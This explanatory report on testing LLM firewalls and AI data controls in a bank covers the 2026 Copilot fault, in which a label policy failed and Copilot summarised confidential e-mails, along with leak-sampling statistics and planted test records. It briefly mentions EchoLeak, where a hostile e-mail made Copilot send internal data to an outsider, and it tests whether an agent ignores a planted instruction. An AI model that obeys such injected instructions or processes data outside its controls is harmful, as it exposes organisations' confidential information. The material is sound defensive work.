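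According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 94% of respondents had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, and 84% had a central forum for governing it. Human approval, pre-launch reviews and vendor checks were widespread. Ongoing monitoring, leakage tests and periodic reviews were significantly less common.

That order of priorities is risky for a firewall, because a filter that passes its review can deteriorate later. For example, Protect AI's detector began flagging 43% of public contracts after an upgrade. Firms also know less about the systems they buy than about those they build. For systems built in-house, 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for outside systems. For outside systems whose failure would matter a great deal, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract.

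In observations published a week before the survey, the FCA reported that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When problems emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them.

FT Longitude's survey is less encouraging. Only 18% of the banks had fully operational AI governance processes, and 42% had no defined "kill switch" for turning off a model that crosses preset limits. These figures are compatible with 94% of UK firms having a policy, since a firm can write one long before it has a working process to enforce it.

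### The Copilot fault of 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's e-mails, documents and chats. Administrators can set a data loss prevention policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with a particular sensitivity label. In early 2026 the policy failed in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Copilot Chat summarised e-mails there despite their "Confidential" label.

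| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Earliest date that Microsoft gives for the fault |
| 3 February | Microsoft logs the fault as CW1226324, identifies a "code issue" and begins to deploy a fix within three hours |
| 10 February | The fix is still spreading through Microsoft's servers |
| About 17 February | BleepingComputer publishes the first news report |
| 18 February | Microsoft says it is contacting some of the affected users |
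| 19 February | Microsoft says some customers have confirmed that the fix works, and expects to finish by its next update |

The dates come from The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* and Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Office365ITPros writes that customers first reported the fault on 21 January, while The Stack considers it unclear whether that is the date of the first reports or of an update that broke the policy. Microsoft explained the cause only as a code issue that allowed Copilot to pick up items in the two folders. It did not make clear whether the error was new or had always been there.

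Inboxes were unaffected, but sent replies often include the messages they answer, so Copilot presumably had access to incoming emails as well, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

If the fault began on 21 January, it ran for 13 days before Microsoft logged it, and another two weeks passed before the press noticed. The alert probably contributed to the delay by describing Copilot as "improperly summarizing" e-mails, which sounds like a complaint about bad summaries. Even the Office365ITPros article's author, who writes about Microsoft 365 for administrators, learned of the problem from a reader's comment, although Microsoft's advisory listed the author's own organisation as affected.

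Microsoft told the press, "This did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." It said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but that Copilot should have excluded the protected content. It also said it had deployed a configuration update for customers worldwide, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*.

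The statement about access is true as far as anyone has established. The user had written the e-mails, which were in their own folders. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, also explains that people could get summaries only of content they already had permission to read.

The reply does not address the purpose of the label policy, which is to limit what the assistant may process, even when the user's entitlements allow them to read it. Suppose the adviser e-mails the legal department to ask whether the bank owes Mrs Lindqvist a refund, and labels the message "Confidential". The adviser may read her own e-mail, but the bank may still want to keep it away from Copilot, perhaps because it has promised not to process legal correspondence with AI, or because a summary could end up in a letter to the customer. The fault defeated both purposes, although it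 showed no one a document they could not already read.

The policies also "remained intact" only in that nobody had deleted them, so an administrator who checked the settings during those weeks would have seen the rule switched on. The Stack asked Microsoft whether any data had left customers' organisations or crossed internal boundaries, but Microsoft did not answer those questions. There is no public evidence that the fault harmed anyone, but there is not enough information to rule it out.

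Tony Redmond, who leads the *Office 365 for IT Pros* e-book series, told The Stack that the episode pointed to poor code review at Microsoft but did not make labels a bad idea. Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Microsoft's competitor AWS, was harsher, arguing that executives think applying a label fulfils their duty of care, when their security is only as good as the provider's latest software change. Both can be right, because labels are useful but customers who depend on someone else's software to enforce them have to keep testing whether it does.

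In 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot. A hostile e-mail could make Copilot pass internal data to an outsider without the user doing anything wrong.

### What breach statistics can show

None of the surveys above compares leaks before and after a company installed a firewall, or companies with a firewall and similar ones without. IBM's annual report on the cost of data breaches comes somewhat closer, because it relates security measures to what happened in breaches. For the 2026 edition, IBM and the Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

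Its most quoted finding is that 92% of companies with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls (Joos, 2026, *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches*). This alone doesn't show that the controls help, because the share might be the same among companies without an incident. As a partial comparison, Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that 40% of all the breached organisations applied access controls to AI models and data, so 60% did not.

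If the two figures measured the same thing, their ratio would show how much more often breached companies without controls had an AI-related incident:

> (92 / 60) ÷ (8 / 40) ≈ 7.7

Much of the almost eightfold difference may come from the way the figures were produced. "Inadequate" is a broader category than "none", and people are more likely to call a control inadequate after it has failed. Companies with AI incidents probably also use more AI. Because the study includes only companies that had a breach, it can't show whether access controls prevent breaches.

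The report also links identity and access management, the systems that control who can log in and what they can open, to breach costs $225,622 below average. That was the second-largest saving among the 20 factors it published. IBM looked at each factor in isolation, and Emerging Europe cautions that the figure is only an association. A company that manages access well probably also has more security staff and finds breaches sooner. The category covers every login in the company, so the result is little evidence of how well LLM firewalls work.

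The share of security incidents that involved shadow AI more than doubled in a year, to 43%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. More than two thirds of the organisations had no governance processes to limit it. A gateway does not help with these incidents unless it brings staff back to an approved tool. Some of the increase may come from companies looking more carefully for shadow AI.

### What a count of blocked prompts is worth

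A firewall that blocks more prompts doesn't necessarily stop more attacks, although vendors can easily report the number blocked and a large number looks like a large benefit. A filter with the error rates that ML6 measured for Cisco would block almost 9,000 of the bank's 100,000 daily prompts, including 84 of the 100 attacks. A filter with the error rates of Unit 42's Platform 2 would block only about 690 prompts, over 90% fewer, but would stop about 91 attacks. The two sets of error rates come from different tests, so this isn't a comparison of the products.

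Repeated attempts also inflate the count. An adviser who rewords a blocked letter three times before giving up produces four blocked prompts but only one potential leak. If she then pastes the letter into a private chatbot, the dashboard still shows four successes even though the data has leaked. The count also omits leaks that the filter missed.

The count is still useful for other purposes. If it suddenly falls to zero, the filter has probably stopped working. The company can also break the count down by type of data and department to see where staff need a better tool. If most blocks come from advisers writing letters, for example, the bank could replace the customers' names instead of refusing the prompts.

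### Does strict blocking push staff to other tools?

A survey for the security company BlackFog suggests that staff may turn to unapproved AI tools. It covered 2,000 employees in the UK and US (SecurityBrief UK, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026), and 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company had no approved option. According to TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026), 60% would accept security risks to work faster or meet a deadline. The Journal of Accountancy also reports that staff use unapproved tools because the approved ones often don't meet their needs.

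These surveys record opinions about missing or poor tools, not what people do when an otherwise good tool refuses a particular prompt. BlackFog also has a commercial interest in alarming results. Some staff probably switch to another tool after a refusal, but the surveys can't show how many.

The number matters a good deal. Suppose 1,000 prompts that would leak data reach the bank's firewall in a month, and it blocks 800. If a quarter of the blocked advisers paste the same text into a private account, 200 leaks happen there, in addition to the 200 that the firewall missed. The real reduction is then 60%, not 80%. In general, if the filter has recall r and a share d of the people it blocks send the text elsewhere, the reduction is:

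> r × (1 − d)

Leaks that move to a private account are also worse than the ones the firewall missed. The bank has no log of them and no contract with the provider that covers the account, so it may never learn that Mrs Lindqvist's complaint is there.

False alarms can do more damage than this formula allows for. An adviser whose harmless prompts keep getting blocked may stop using the approved assistant, and the firewall then checks none of her work. The bank can look for this when it tightens a filter. If connections to public chatbots rise only in the departments with the strict setting, the setting is probably the cause. Replacing the sensitive data instead of blocking the prompt gives people much less reason to switch to a public chatbot.

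### Counting the leaks that got through

To find out what a filter missed, reviewers have to read a random sample of the prompts it let through, in the form they left the company.

Suppose reviewers at the bank read 2,000 such prompts and find 6 with personal or confidential data that should have been stopped or replaced. The estimated rate is 6 / 2,000 = 0.3%, but it is uncertain because the sample contains so few leaks. The exact binomial method, a standard way to calculate this uncertainty, gives a 95% range of about 0.11% to 0.65%. If the true rate were 0.11%, a sample this size would contain six or more leaks only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.65%, the sample would contain six or fewer only about 2.5% of the time.

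At that rate, every million prompts passed would contain about 3,000 leaks, with a range of 1,100 to 6,500. The bank can conclude that it has thousands of leaks per million rather than dozens, but it could not detect a modest improvement from a sample this small. If the reviewers read ten times as many prompts (20,000) and found 60 leaks, the range for the leak rate would narrow to between 0.23% and 0.39%. At a minute per prompt, the larger review takes about 333 hours and the smaller one about 33.

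If the bank finds no leaks in a sample of 2,000 prompts, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.15%, or 1,500 per million. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a good approximation of this limit.

The bank can also use the sample to estimate the filter's recall on real traffic, which no vendor's test can measure. Suppose the filter passed a million prompts in the month and correctly stopped 12,000 leaks. With an estimated 3,000 misses, its recall is 12,000 / 15,000, or 80%, and the uncertainty in the misses gives a range of 65% to 92%. The bank also has to check a sample of the blocked prompts to exclude false alarms from the 12,000.

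Reviewers can find more leaks per hour if they read more prompts from the departments where leaks are likely, but then the bank has to weight the results. Say that customer-facing staff write 10% of the prompts, and the reviewers read 1,000 of theirs and 1,000 from everyone else. They find five leaks in the first group and one in the second:

> 0.10 × 0.5% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.14%

Simply dividing six by 2,000 would again give 0.3%, more than double the right answer.

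The reviewers will also miss leaks, particularly those without a name or number, such as the widow's pension transfer. Two people can estimate how many by reading the same prompts independently. If one finds five leaks, the other finds four, and three are the same, they have found six between them. The usual estimate of the true number is 5 × 4 / 3, or nearly seven. This is probably somewhat low, because both reviewers tend to overlook the same difficult cases.

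Reviewers need the full text of prompts, but a gateway like PayPal's keeps none in its usage records, so it would have to save a small random sample of prompts separately. The bank should restrict who can open the sample, delete it after the review, and tell staff that reviewers may read their prompts.

### Planting test records

Reviewers who sample prompts once a quarter could discover a fault like Copilot's months after it began. Test records can reveal one much sooner. The bank invents a customer, puts her name and account number in places where a control should catch them, and has a program check every day whether it does.

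Office365ITPros tested the Copilot policy by hand after Microsoft's fix had arrived, sending a message labelled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asking Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose its content. The same test on 21 January would presumably have exposed the fault.

Where the record sits makes all the difference. A labelled message in the inbox would have passed every day while the policy was failing, because the fault affected only Sent Items and Drafts. The bank therefore needs a test record for each route that the data can take:

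| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A prompt with the invented customer's account number | The gateway replaces the number before the outside model receives it |
| A labelled e-mail in each mail folder | The assistant doesn't summarise it |
| A memo that only the legal department may read | A test account with an adviser's rights gets no trace of it |
| A letter with a harmless planted instruction | The agent ignores the instruction |
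| An answer that contains another invented customer's details | The filter on answers stops it |

It takes repeated tests to catch a control that fails only occasionally. If a filter silently skips 5% of requests, a single test has a 5% chance of detecting the fault, but 60 tests have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of detecting it at least once.

Test records can't replace the sample, because they contain only the kinds of leak that the bank thought of. A filter that catches every invented account number may still miss surnames in badly typed messages. The program should also change the names and numbers regularly. Otherwise, a filter could pass only because somebody added the test customer to its word list.
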